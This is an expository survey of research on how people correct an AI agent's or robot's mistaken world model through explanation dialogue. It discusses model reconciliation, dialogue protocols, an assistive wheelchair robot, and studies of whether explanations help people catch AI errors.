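# How people correct an AI agent's mistaken world model through explanation dialogue

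## What does it mean to correct an agent's world model by explaining?

An AI agent's world model is what the agent takes to be true of its surroundings and of what its own actions do. The agent uses the model to predict and plan, so a mistake in the model tends to cause a mistake in the plan. Sometimes the person working with the agent notices first. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, give an example to illustrate a system they built for a wheelchair with a robotic arm. The robot does not open a drawer, and its user asks why. The robot answers that the drawer is already open. The user replies, "But the drawer is actually closed!" The robot then changes its record of the drawer and can open it. This exchange does not come from a logged trial.

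The user can correct the robot because it gives a reason for refusing, which she can compare with the drawer in front of her. A bare refusal could have come from a jammed joint, a handle out of reach or a skill that nobody had programmed, and she would have had nothing in particular to contradict. Most research on explainable AI looks at how explanations affect the person who receives them, but here the explanation also lets that person correct the robot.

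### Actions, goals and beliefs

When a person corrects a robot, the mistake may be in the robot's actions, its goal, or its model of the world.

*Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections* (2022) is about correcting an agent's actions. An instructor gives the agent an instruction and corrects it when it handles the wrong object. The agent then pursues the original instruction with the correction appended, and its model of the room can remain unchanged.

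*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) is about how a robot learns a person's goals. When she pushes the robot's arm away from some region, the robot treats the push as evidence about her objective, which it represents as numerical weights on features of its behaviour. It can learn more from several pushes taken together than from each push on its own. Much robotics research treats corrections this way, according to the review of earlier work in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026). The review also mentions a known problem with this approach, which is that a correction may express something outside the hypotheses the robot can consider, and a robot that learns from it anyway will draw the wrong conclusion.

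In the drawer example, the user and the robot hold different beliefs about a fact. They have the same goal and agree on how to pull a handle.

Correcting an agent's world model can look identical to expressing a preference. If someone pulls a robot's arm back from a shelf, she may dislike the route, or she may know that the shelf is loose. A robot built to infer only goals will conclude that she wants it to keep away from shelves, and it will go on treating the loose one as sound.

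*Language-Guided World Models* (2024) describes a practical advantage of correcting an agent's beliefs. An agent that plans from a world model derives all its policies (its rules for choosing actions) from that model, so a person who changes the model adjusts many policies at once. A mistaken change can therefore make many policies worse.

An agent can also hold more than one kind of belief about the world. The wheelchair robot keeps a database of the object types it knows, a list of the particular objects it currently detects, and a set of rules about which actions are possible when. Roboticists often use "world model" only for the list of current objects, but the wider sense of the term covers all three, and an error in any of them can block a task. Besch and colleagues let the user correct mistakes about the present scene, such as an undetected mug or a misread drawer. They don't let the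 user add new types of object or new skills, because these often require expert modules that a user cannot supply in conversation.

### Planning models and the Fetch robot

If an agent records a closed drawer as open, it has a single fact wrong. Mistakes about what actions require and cause are harder to spot. Automated planning has the clearest notation for these mistakes. A planning model is a world model written as explicit facts, goals and actions, and the standard notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

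Each action in such a model has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can carry it out, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines an action *a* by a cost and three sets of facts: pre(*a*), eff⁺(*a*) and eff⁻(*a*). If the current state *s* lacks any fact in pre(*a*), the action fails. Otherwise, the new state is *s* with the facts in eff⁺(*a*) added and those in eff⁻(*a*) removed. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one in which the goal holds. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and the plan with the lowest cost is optimal. These definitions are all relative to the model, so a planner can correctly prove that a plan is optimal in a model that misdescribes the world.

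Their running example is the Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm and a torso that goes up and down. Before it drives, the Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso, or it may topple. Its "move" action in PDDL therefore has the precondition `(and (robot-at ?from) (hand-tucked) (crouched))`. The "tuck" action has no preconditions, and it leaves the robot both tucked and crouched because the torso comes down to let the arm rest on the base. A separate "crouch" action only lowers the torso. The robot's best plan for carrying a block to another place is to pick up the block, tuck, move, and put the block down.

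A person who has not read the manual may have a simpler model of the robot, in which it only needs to be at its starting point to move, and tucking affects only the arm. She expects the robot to pick up the block, move and put it down, so the tuck looks unnecessary to her. If she were steering and left out the tuck, the robot could fall over. Chakraborti and colleagues include a photograph of a Fetch that had fallen this way.

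### Explanation that changes only the person's model

The robot could avoid the disagreement by adopting the plan the human expects, where that is feasible. Chakraborti and colleagues discuss this option, which changes the robot's behaviour but neither model. They propose instead that the robot keep its plan and explain it. They call this process model reconciliation, and define it as making the smallest change to the human's model needed for the robot's plan to be optimal in it.

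To make "smallest" precise, they break each model into elementary statements, such as "move has the precondition hand-tucked". The robot's model and the person's differ in three of these: the two missing preconditions of "move" and the missing effect of "tuck". A search starts from the person's model, edits one statement at a time, and stops at the first edited model *M′* where C(π\*, *M′*) = C\*(*M′*), meaning that no plan in that model has a lower cost than the robot's plan π\*. For the Fetch, one edit is enough. Once the robot explains that moving requires a tucked arm, the four-step plan becomes the best one in the person's model.

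She still does not know everything in the robot's model. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) suppose she later finds out that the robot must also be crouched before it moves. Because she does not know that tucking makes the robot crouch, the plan now seems to her to lack a crouching step, and the explanation she accepted earlier no longer justifies the plan. A longer explanation would have prevented this by also telling her that tucking makes the robot crouch and that moving requires crouching. After that, no further fact about the robot's model could make the plan look wrong to her.

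Chakraborti and colleagues make the strong simplifying assumptions that the robot has the person's model available in PDDL and that the person can work out optimal plans as well as the planner can. For correcting agents, a far more important assumption is that every edit in the search must agree with the robot's model. The robot may add a statement to the person's model only if its own model contains it, and no edit can change the robot's model. If the robot's model is false, the procedure runs just as before and leads the person to the false belief in the fewest edits.

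Researchers in this line of work openly assume that the robot's model is correct. Sreedharan and colleagues refer to it as "the robot's ground truth". In *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming*, Zhang and Zakershahrak (2019) write that the robot takes its model to be correct, and they argue in a footnote that a robot that knew its model was wrong would already have updated it. That is a fair point, but a robot whose model lacks a precondition can't detect the omission on its own, because it checks its plans against that same model. It can learn of the omission only from a failure in the world or from someone who knows better.

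The early papers do mention that an explanation could lead to a correction of the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues remark briefly that the person who hears an explanation may decline to adopt it and negotiate instead, for example "to update the robot's model", but they do not say how. Zhang and Zakershahrak observe that an explanation may end in an "error report" if the robot's model turns out to be incorrect, and *Order Matters* (2020) repeats the point, but neither paper describes what should happen to the report. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), a review of the field, named changes to the AI system's model as the other direction that explanation in planning could take, but found no work that yet produced such explanations. Adding dialogue did not by itself make the robot's model open to correction. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the robot does not know the person's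 model and learns about it from her responses, yet her model is still treated as an approximation of the robot's.

*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) reverses this assumption in a logical account where the user corrects the agent and the user's knowledge is treated as the truth. In one example, an agent knows that glass is fragile but doesn't know that an object is made of glass. It picks the object up, drops it, and remains unaware that it has broken. The user explains by supplying the smallest missing fact, that the object is glass. The account covers agents that lack knowledge or hold false beliefs about the initial situation, but for simplicity it requires every agent to be right about how actions work. It could therefore handle the drawer example, but not a robot that is wrong about what driving requires.

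Treating the user as the standard of truth simplifies the mathematics, but it is risky in a setting such as a kitchen, where the user may have misremembered something. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents one of several frameworks for two-way dialogue, in which either the user or the robot can start with an incomplete model.

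### The Fetch example reversed

A case in which the robot is wrong about its own actions illustrates what correction in the other direction requires. This case is constructed from the Fetch example, and Chakraborti and colleagues did not study it. The robot's model of "move" lacks both special preconditions, the tucked arm and the crouch. Its model of "tuck" is correct and includes both as effects. The person has worked with the Fetch before and knows that it must meet both conditions before moving.

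| | Robot's model in the original example | Person's model in the original example | Robot's model in the reversed example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What "move" requires, besides being at the starting point | arm tucked, crouched | nothing | nothing |
| What "tuck" achieves | arm tucked, crouched | arm tucked | arm tucked, crouched |
| Best plan according to the model | pick up, tuck, move, put down | pick up, move, put down | pick up, move, put down |
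| What happens if the robot carries the plan out | it delivers the block | it may topple | it may topple |

The reversal is not exact, because the person in the original example was also wrong about tucking. The reversed example leaves "tuck" intact, so the robot already has the action it needs, but its model gives it no reason to use it.

Suppose the person asks why the robot's plan doesn't include tucking its arm. A robot that practises one-way reconciliation will answer that moving does not require a tucked arm. This answer accurately reflects the robot's model, and a newcomer might accept it. But this person disagrees, and she can simply say that the plan will fail. This is an objection, a statement that the agent's plan, answer or stated reason is wrong. She can also say that the robot will fall over because it must tuck its arm and lower its torso before it drives. This is a counter-explanation,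 an objection that also says why the agent is wrong and so points to a part of its model.

*Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) examines this second kind of reply across many sorts of AI system. In one example, a program works out a database query from the records a user marks as wanted or unwanted. The program can learn from the marks which records she wants, but not what they have in common. If she can also pick out the column that determined her choice, or state that the salary is large, the program learns something about her reasons. The paper also points out that an expert may agree with a system's output but reject the reason given for it, so an objection can be useful even when the answer is right. It cautions that some people's explanations should be treated as ground truth and others only as advice, depending on how much the person knows.

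### The steps of a correction

Several steps have to happen in order before the robot can learn what the person knows about the Fetch, and the attempt can fail at any step.

First, the agent must give a reason that exposes the faulty part of its model. This is easy in the drawer example because the false fact is itself the reason. The fault in the reversed Fetch is an omission, so the robot will expose it only if it lists what it assumes "move" requires. The wording of the explanation also matters. Besch and colleagues tested their system's explanations of unmet preconditions on 11 recorded situations, each run three times, and judged 78.8% of them correct. The failures came mainly from odd names in the robot's database. For example, a kitchen cabinet was listed under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", and the language model that wrote the explanations sometimes misinterpreted this as an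 IKEA bag. Adding a small dictionary of such terms raised the figure to 92.4%. The sample is small, and the same language model did half of the grading, although its verdicts agreed closely with those of the author who graded the rest.

Then the person has to see the error. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) describes two ways she can find it. She can read the model itself, translated into plain English, or a plan made from it, and some constraints will occur to her only when she sees the plan. Either would have revealed the error in one model that GPT-4 wrote, which required an object to be on a cutting board and on a piece of furniture at the same time before anyone could slice it. With the Fetch, the error is probably easier to notice in the plan. A list of preconditions with two items missing looks much like a complete list, but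 anyone who has seen a robot fall would be alarmed to see one about to drive with its arm stretched out.

The agent must next recognize that her objection is a correction to its world model. "Tuck your arm first" sounds like an order, and a robot that takes it as a correction only to its current action will tuck its arm on this trip but drive off with it out on the next.

Once the agent understands that its model is in question, it has to find the faulty part. "You will fall over" could point to a missing precondition of "move" or to a false record of where the arm is now. A counter-explanation narrows the search but doesn't always identify the fault. Even when the person has spoken clearly, the agent has to do some reasoning to repair the reversed Fetch model.

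The agent then changes the model. Correcting a wrong fact about the present scene can be simple. When a user of the wheelchair robot says "But the microwave is open!", the system matches her words to an entry in its record and overwrites that entry. An edit to "move" has wider consequences because it affects every later plan in which the robot drives.

The last step is to check the correction for several kinds of error. The agent may have misheard, so Moorman and colleagues have the robot state the update it has made, and they also ask the person to restate what the robot has told her. The new model may also be faulty or incomplete. If the Fetch learns only that its arm must be tucked, it will deliver the block safely because tucking also makes it crouch, but its model will still lack the second precondition. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher,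 2026) describes a stricter test, in which users supply plans known to work and plans known to fail, and the repaired model must agree with all of them. Finally, the person may be wrong. When a precondition is in dispute, the wheelchair robot's procedure accepts the user's claim, so if the microwave is in fact closed, the correction introduces an error into the robot's model.

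## How is the dialogue organised so that the agent's model can change?

An agent can discuss its plan with a person at length without changing its model. Whether the person's objection changes the model depends on the rules of the dialogue, which determine who may speak, which replies the agent can process, and whose model can change. Three designs published between 2022 and 2026 have very different rules.

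### Rounds of proposal and response

The original form of model reconciliation requires the robot to have a copy of the person's model, which it rarely has. In *On Model Reconciliation*, Ho Tuan Dung and Tran Cao Son replace the copy with a dialogue. The robot opens each round with a proposal consisting of its optimal plan π and an explanation ε. The explanation is a set of statements for the person to add to her model or delete from it, and is empty in the first round. The person checks the proposal against her model and gives one of four responses.

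| Response | What the person is telling the robot | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | With the explanation included, your plan is optimal in my model | Ends the dialogue |
| Inapplicable | I already have a statement you want me to add, or I never had one you want me to delete | Drops that statement from all later proposals |
| Not executable | Your plan fails in my model, at this step and for this reason | Looks for changes to her model that would make the plan work |
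| Better plan | My model still contains this shorter plan | Looks for changes to her model that would rule her plan out |

In one example, block *a* is on top of block *b*, and the goal is to get *b* on top of *a*. The robot's four-step plan is to lift *a* off, put it down, pick up *b*, and stack it on *a*. The person's model lacks several preconditions, including the one that a robot must be holding a block before it can stack it, so she proposes a one-step plan to stack *b* on *a*. The robot finds that this step fails in its own model and tells her about the missing precondition. She accepts this and proposes a two-step plan to pick up *b* and stack it on *a*. The robot replies that it can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. She then can't find a plan shorter than the robot's, and she agrees to it.

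A "not executable" response gives the robot more information, because it names the failing step and the condition that doesn't hold there. In another example, three blocks stand in a tower, *a* on *b* on *c*, and the person objects that the robot can't lift *b* at the third step because *b* isn't clear. The robot's model also requires *b* to be clear, so the robot infers that an earlier step should have cleared *b* and that the person's model lacks this effect.

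A "better plan" response leaves more possibilities open. Her plan could rest on a missing precondition, a wrong effect or a wrong fact about the starting position, and the robot can't tell which. It queues the possible combinations of corrections and tries the smallest first, which Dung and Son themselves call brute force.

The robot learns a good deal about the person's model from her objections. It records the explanations it has tried and the statements she has reported as redundant. But no step in its procedure changes the robot's own model.

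The reversed Fetch example, in which the robot doesn't know that it must tuck its arm and lower its torso before driving, shows the consequence. Dung and Son did not study this case, but their algorithm determines what would happen. The robot proposes to pick up the block, drive, and put the block down. The person gives the correct counter-explanation that the plan is not executable because, at the second step, the arm isn't tucked and the torso isn't lowered. The robot finds neither condition among its own preconditions for "move", so it concludes that the person's model contains two preconditions too many. It asks her to delete one, then the other, and when neither deletion alone makes the plan work in her model, it asks her to delete both.

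She cannot refuse, because none of the four responses means "that statement is false". The closest is "inapplicable", which she can use only to report that a change is redundant. Once she has made both deletions, her model contains no plan shorter than the robot's, so she accepts. The dialogue counts as a success, and the robot drives with its arm extended.

Dung and Son rule this case out by assuming that the person's model approximates the robot's, so a condition that appears only in her model must be her mistake. They also assume that the two parties share a vocabulary for facts, that messages arrive intact, and that both are truthful. Truthfulness would not have helped the person with the Fetch, because the robot was accurately reporting what its model contained.

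Their experiments make the same assumption. A second program played the person, using a copy of the robot's model that they had damaged in one of six ways, for example by removing a random precondition from every action, so every disagreement was the simulated person's error. On twelve problems from three standard planning domains, the system found the same explanations as earlier systems that had the person's model from the start. It needed between one and seven rounds, and the number depended little on how much there was to explain. One dialogue conveyed 41 changes in three rounds. The dialogue itself took little time, but both sides had to replan as it went on. In the slowest run, planning took 4,120 of the 4,124 seconds.

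In later work, the person contributes more to the dialogue, but the person's model is still the only one that can be revised. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023), the agent and the user exchange formal arguments to help the user understand the agent's decisions. The agent again has no prior copy of the user's model. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) covers machines that combine discrete steps with continuous motion, in cases where the agent has found that no plan can reach the goal. The person proposes a plan, the agent explains why it fails, and she updates her model and tries again until she has no more plans to propose. If the agent were wrong about whether a location was blocked, she would adopt its mistake.

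For the robot's model to change, Dung and Son's protocol would need to add at least a response that lets the person reject the robot's statement as false and a way for the robot to decide which of the two models to change.

### When either side may lack a fact

Moorman and colleagues assume that neither the person nor the robot has a complete model. The robot chooses actions using a policy π_R, while the person expects it to follow π̂_R. Likewise, the person follows a policy π_H, and the robot's prediction of it is π̂_H. The dialogue is meant to reduce the distances d(π_R, π̂_R) and d(π_H, π̂_H), and it stops when both have fallen below a threshold.

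In a constructed example, a person and a robot are laying a table. The robot heads to the cupboard for plates, but the person knows they are in the dishwasher. The robot has a message, which she hasn't seen, that two guests have cancelled. She expects it to go to the dishwasher, and it expects her to lay fewer places than she does, so both distances between expected and actual behaviour are large.

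The person can start the dialogue by interrupting when the robot does something she didn't expect, and the robot can start it when she does something it didn't predict. Moorman and colleagues treat reconciling the two models as necessary only when they differ enough to affect the task, so a disagreement about the colour of the plates would not require a dialogue.

A language model then identifies which facts caused the mismatch and whether the robot or the person is missing them. The robot's model changes if it is missing the fact about the dishwasher, and the person's changes if she doesn't know about the guests. Finally, both restate what they have learned.

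The language model's decision about who is missing a fact matters most here, because it replaces the assumption that the robot is right. If the language model wrongly identifies the person as the one missing a fact, the robot will again assume it is right and explain to her why the plates are in the cupboard.

In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025) tested how well language models track teammates' beliefs through six recorded dialogues by comparing their output with a ground-truth account. The models described simple passages coherently but made systematic errors when they had to reason about space or interpret hesitations and false starts. Newer models may do better, but both difficulties are likely to arise with a household robot, since many corrections are about where something is and people rarely speak in finished sentences.

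Two-way dialogue also takes time and attention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had people work with an agent driven by a language model, in a shared workspace and in real time. Most participants thought that talking added to their burden, and teams that communicated in both directions performed worse. The agent's ability to reason about its partner's mind did not significantly affect performance, but it helped people understand the agent. These results suggest that a robot should ask few questions while someone is busy, although the experiment did not test correcting a faulty model, where a short interruption might keep a task from failing.

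Moorman and colleagues propose a study with human participants but report no results, and none appear to have been published as of October 2026, so the benefits of their framework are still unmeasured.

### Agreement is not accuracy

The stopping rule in this framework compares each party's behaviour with the other's expectations, but it doesn't compare either party's model with the world. Suppose a newcomer working with the faulty Fetch shares the robot's belief that it can drive with its arm out. She expects it to pick up the block and go, and the robot expects her to let it. Both distances are zero and neither party is surprised, so no dialogue begins, and the robot may fall over on the way.

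A dialogue can also lead both parties into the same error. The robot might talk an experienced user out of a true belief, or the user might persuade the robot of something false. Either way, the distances shrink. The closing restatements don't expose the error, because they confirm only that each side has understood the other, and a robot can accurately restate something false.

Predicting someone's behaviour is also a weaker condition than sharing their beliefs. A technician who has often watched the Fetch fail to tuck its arm will predict the next failure. If the robot has also learned to expect her to reach for the controls at that moment, the two can predict each other well while the error in the robot's model remains. She can still interrupt, but the stopping rule doesn't indicate that anything is left to correct.

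Dung and Son's protocol has a related weakness, because it stops as soon as the person accepts the plan. When the dialogue in their two-block example ends, the person's model still lacks the precondition that one block must be on another before it can be lifted off. The two-block problem doesn't expose this omission, which appears only when she faces the three-block tower and proposes to lift *a* off *c*, although *a* is on *b*. Here the error is in the person's model, but an error in a robot's model could stay hidden in the same way through any number of successful dialogues about tasks that don't depend on it.

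Researchers who study human teams have long distinguished how similar the members' mental models are from how accurate they are. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, for example, examined the two separately in 71 action teams. More recently, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, classified the discrepancies that arise in team dialogue as unsupported beliefs, false beliefs, contradictions or omissions. Because false beliefs are a separate category, an error counts even if teammates don't contradict each other. They applied the scheme to twenty pairs of people identifying objects together over four levels of a task. The average number of discrepancies a pair had produced so far helped to predict how many it would produce next, though more reliably for some types than others. A robot could perhaps use such a count to judge when to check that it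 and its partner understand each other.

Moorman and colleagues also distinguish accuracy from alignment, and their proposed study would measure each separately. An experimenter who has set up the room knows the right answer and can score both models against it. A robot in someone's kitchen doesn't have that answer, so it needs evidence from outside the conversation to check whether an agreed statement is true, such as a camera image or the result of trying the action.

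### A wheelchair robot that edits its own record

The assistive robot built by Besch and colleagues consults its camera for only some corrections. They took inspiration from Dung and Son's dialogue and describe their method as in line with Moorman and colleagues' proposal, to which they add a working system. The robot uses the user's latest question to estimate one difference at a time between its model and the user's, without trying to reconstruct the user's whole model.

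The user always starts the dialogue by asking, in her own words, a question like "Why can't you do this with that object?" In most earlier work on recovering from failures with human help, the robot detects the failure and asks for assistance. But a robot that has overlooked a mug may not detect any failure, so it helps if the user can raise the problem.

The system distinguishes four kinds of divergence between the user's model and its own, depending on whether the divergence concerns objects or actions and whether it concerns the robot's general knowledge or the present scene.

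| | Objects | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | The robot doesn't know this type of object, such as a toy pineapple | The robot has never been trained to do this, such as cutting an apple |
| Present scene | The robot knows the type but hasn't located one here, such as a purple mug | The robot could do this, but according to its record a precondition is unmet, such as holding the thermos before pouring |

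A fifth possibility is a "false divergence", where the question implies a difference that doesn't exist. For example, the user may ask why the robot can't grasp an apple when in fact it can.

The robot searches its models in a fixed order to find out which of these applies. It uses a language model for the comparisons, so "greenish cup" can match an entry for a green mug.

1. The robot looks for the object in its database of known types. If the type is missing, it tells the user that it doesn't know the object.
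2. It looks for the requested action among those it can carry out now. If the action is there, it tells her that she can go ahead.
3. It looks for the particular object in its record of the scene. If the object is missing, it tells her that it hasn't located one.
4. It looks through its blocked actions, which it stores together with the preconditions that block them. If the action is on the list, it names the unmet precondition. If not, it tells her that it hasn't been trained to do this.

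The search stops at the first explanation it finds, so a robot that has overlooked the mug and misread the microwave door will mention only the mug. The user will have to ask again after dealing with the mug.

The fixed order makes it easy to trace each answer to one of the robot's models, but a bad match can misdirect the search. In a preliminary trial, the language model took a "greenish mug" to be present because the scene contained a green apple. If the robot has missed the object but the user is told she can go ahead, she can still disagree, and the system then treats the problem as a missing object.

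After the explanation, the user either accepts it or replies with a rebuttal. The system can act on her rebuttal if it concerns the present scene. What happens next depends on whether she disputes a precondition or the absence of an object.

If the user disputes a precondition, the robot overwrites the matching entry in its record based only on what she says, without looking at the object again. This immediately changes which actions it can take. For example, while the record lists the microwave as closed, the robot can't close it. Once the entry is changed to open, the robot can close the microwave but can no longer open it.

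If the user tells the robot that an object is there after all, a vision-language model, which processes images together with text, first searches the current camera image for the object she described. If the model finds it, it suggests how to move the wheelchair for a clearer view, so that the robot's ordinary perception system can detect the object and add it to the record. If it finds no match, or if moving doesn't help, the language model adds the object anyway. The user then drives the gripper towards the object so that the robot has a position for it.

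The camera can therefore support a true claim but can't overrule a false one. This makes sense because the user is correcting the robot after its perception has failed. If the robot had to detect the mug itself, she could never tell it about a mug that its camera can't pick out. She is also sitting right next to the robot and can usually see the counter. But if she is mistaken, the robot will record a mug that doesn't exist, because the system has no step for weighing her rebuttal against other evidence.

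### What Besch and colleagues tested

Besch and colleagues first tried the system on the real robot, speaking to it themselves. In one sequence, the robot answered questions covering each type of divergence. In another, they corrected it about a greenish cup and a thermos bottle, leaving out the camera step for simplicity. Before the corrections, the robot had not offered to grasp either object. Afterwards it offered both actions, and the experimenters completed them with it.

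They then ran a larger test on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot with the same models. The test used 40 episodes, each with a photograph, a matching record of the scene, a user's question and sometimes a follow-up. They ran each episode three times and graded the 120 replies. In the 13 episodes about an object missing from the record, the system explained the problem correctly every time. The 11 episodes about an unmet precondition produced the figures given earlier, 78.79% correct without the dictionary of uncommon names and 92.42% with it. The other 16 episodes tested its advice on how to move to find an object, and 78.12% of that advice was correct.

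For comparison, Besch and colleagues gave the same vision-language model the photographs and some general background but no access to the robot's models. It did considerably worse on all three tests. This makes sense because the reason for a refusal often lies in the robot's record, and a photograph of a closed drawer can't show that the robot has recorded it as open. The advice on movement may have had a different problem, which they suggest is that vision-language models, or at least the small one they used, are weak at spatial reasoning.

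None of these scores measures how well the robot's model changes. Two of the tests evaluate explanations, and the third evaluates advice about moving the wheelchair or a statement that the object isn't there. The evidence that a rebuttal can correct the robot's record comes from the cup and thermos sequence, in which researchers who knew what was on the counter corrected the robot. Besch and colleagues report no test of a false rebuttal. They haven't yet run a user study, which they name as a next step.

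Studies that involve users might not settle which design works best. In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 articles on robots that use language models, all of which included some interaction with users or evaluation by them. They found the research largely exploratory, with set-ups and measures that varied widely between studies.

The wheelchair robot also can't yet handle several objects of the same type, such as a row of kitchen drawers. Even when a user correctly says that "the drawer" is closed, the robot has to know which drawer she means before it can correct the entry.

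## Can people find the agent's error from what it explains?

The wheelchair robot's user can see the drawer, so she objects as soon as the robot tells her it is open. Most errors in a model are harder to spot. Experiments on whether explanations help people notice these errors have had mixed results. Most used classifiers and question-answering systems, which are simpler to study than robots.

### EluciDebug

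*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) reports one of the more encouraging results. In explanatory debugging, a system explains each of its predictions and the person corrects the explanation. According to the survey *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), this was the first framework to explicitly use explanations in interactive machine learning. Kulesza and colleagues built it into EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email client and sorts messages into two folders by topic.

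EluciDebug showed the words that influenced its prediction for each message, coloured by topic and sized by influence. A bar chart showed the sizes of the two folders, because the classifier also favoured the larger one. Another panel listed every word the classifier used, with a bar for its importance to each topic. Users could drag these bars up or down, add or remove words, and undo any change. They could also label whole messages. Arrows and shading marked the predictions that changed after each action.

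In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that separated messages about hockey from those about baseball. The classifier started with ten labelled examples. Forty people used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages.

| | With explanations | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
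| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| Accuracy (F1) with the words the classifier was using | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy (F1) recalculated with all words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and both false alarms and missed cases lower it. On average, people who saw the explanations removed 7.4 of the classifier's ten original words and added 34.5 new ones, so they evidently disagreed with many of its choices. Their classifiers were better at the end of the session. Explanations made each correction more valuable, but when Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the results using every available word, the control group's classifiers did better because that group had labelled almost four times as many messages.

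The understanding test asked people to predict how a small classifier would sort twelve short messages, and why. The explanation group did better mainly on questions about words with no obvious connection to the topic, scoring 6.8 out of 8 against the control group's 2.8. Only the explanation group could see a chart of the important words during the test, so some of its advantage may have come from reading the chart. On questions about folder size, the explanation group scored 1.8 out of 8 and the control group 0.6, and most people in both groups got none right. The explanation group had worked for half an hour with a bar chart showing this information, yet few of them would probably have noticed if that part of the model had been faulty.

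The experiment also can't separate the benefit of seeing the classifier's reasons from the benefit of being able to edit them, because one group could do both and the other could do neither.

### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations without letting people edit the system. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering questions from a law school admission test. They selected examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so each had a chance to catch the other's mistakes. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

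On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. They tended to help when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the law questions.

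The exception was the book reviews, where explaining the answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on this task were easy to recognise, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

A person's own knowledge also mattered in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), a study of people training a model to predict whether someone earns more than $80,000 a year. One group of twelve judged the model's predictions alone, and another twelve also saw a bar chart of the features behind each prediction. The chart helped people who had done well in practice trials to judge correctly, but made those who had done badly more inclined to agree with wrong predictions. This is anchoring, in which a person's judgement shifts towards the model's answer after seeing its reasons. The groups were very small and the statistical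 evidence for mistaken agreement was borderline, so the result needs repeating.

In the same study, participants rated the model's reasons lower when its prediction was wrong than when it was right, so the reasons carried some information about errors. People also commented on a wider range of features when they could see the chart. But most of their usable comments were about the weight of a feature already shown, and only one participant proposed adding a missing feature. People correcting the faulty Fetch face the same difficulty, because its error is also an omission.

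### Explanations from language models

Language models can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. When the model was wrong, people gave the right answer 21.8% of the time with neither an explanation nor sources, and 17.2% of the time with only an explanation. They gave the right answer 31.8% of the time with only sources, and 23.1% of the time with both.

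Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that participants probably couldn't solve themselves. They showed high school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with a language model's answer, and half the answers were wrong. There were 25 people in each of five conditions. The paper's introduction claims that one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. But the paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and that share was lower when the answer came with an argument in its favour (43.9%) than when it was shown alone (47.3%).

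This measure can be misleading, because it also falls when people accept more correct answers. The share of wrong answers that people accepted is more relevant to finding errors. The paper's figures imply that this share was about 54% when people saw only the answer and 58% when they also saw the supporting argument. That fits the earlier pattern, but each condition included only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference is roughly four judgements.

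People can also miss errors in plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of language-model agents as everyday assistants, some users didn't notice that the itinerary the agent chose conflicted with the task's requirements. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study in a PDDL domain, found signs that letting the model refine its plan could increase people's trust without making them better at judging whether the plan was correct.

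### How a correct objection can be lost

An explanation is most dangerous to correction when the person already knows what the agent has missed. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) studied this situation with 752 people acting as hiring managers. In the first half, participants saw each job candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the second half, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined the right decision. The AI, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had this rating, and the experimenters told participants so. Each participant made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again.

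| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, second half | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the first half to the second, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups made better decisions once they had the extra rating, but those who saw the AI's reasoning benefited less from it. The effect was modest, and people kept most of the advantage of their own knowledge. Still, the effect appeared even though participants knew what the AI was missing and had committed to an answer before seeing its recommendation. Showing less of the reasoning made no clear difference. These averages don't show how often someone abandoned a correct first decision.

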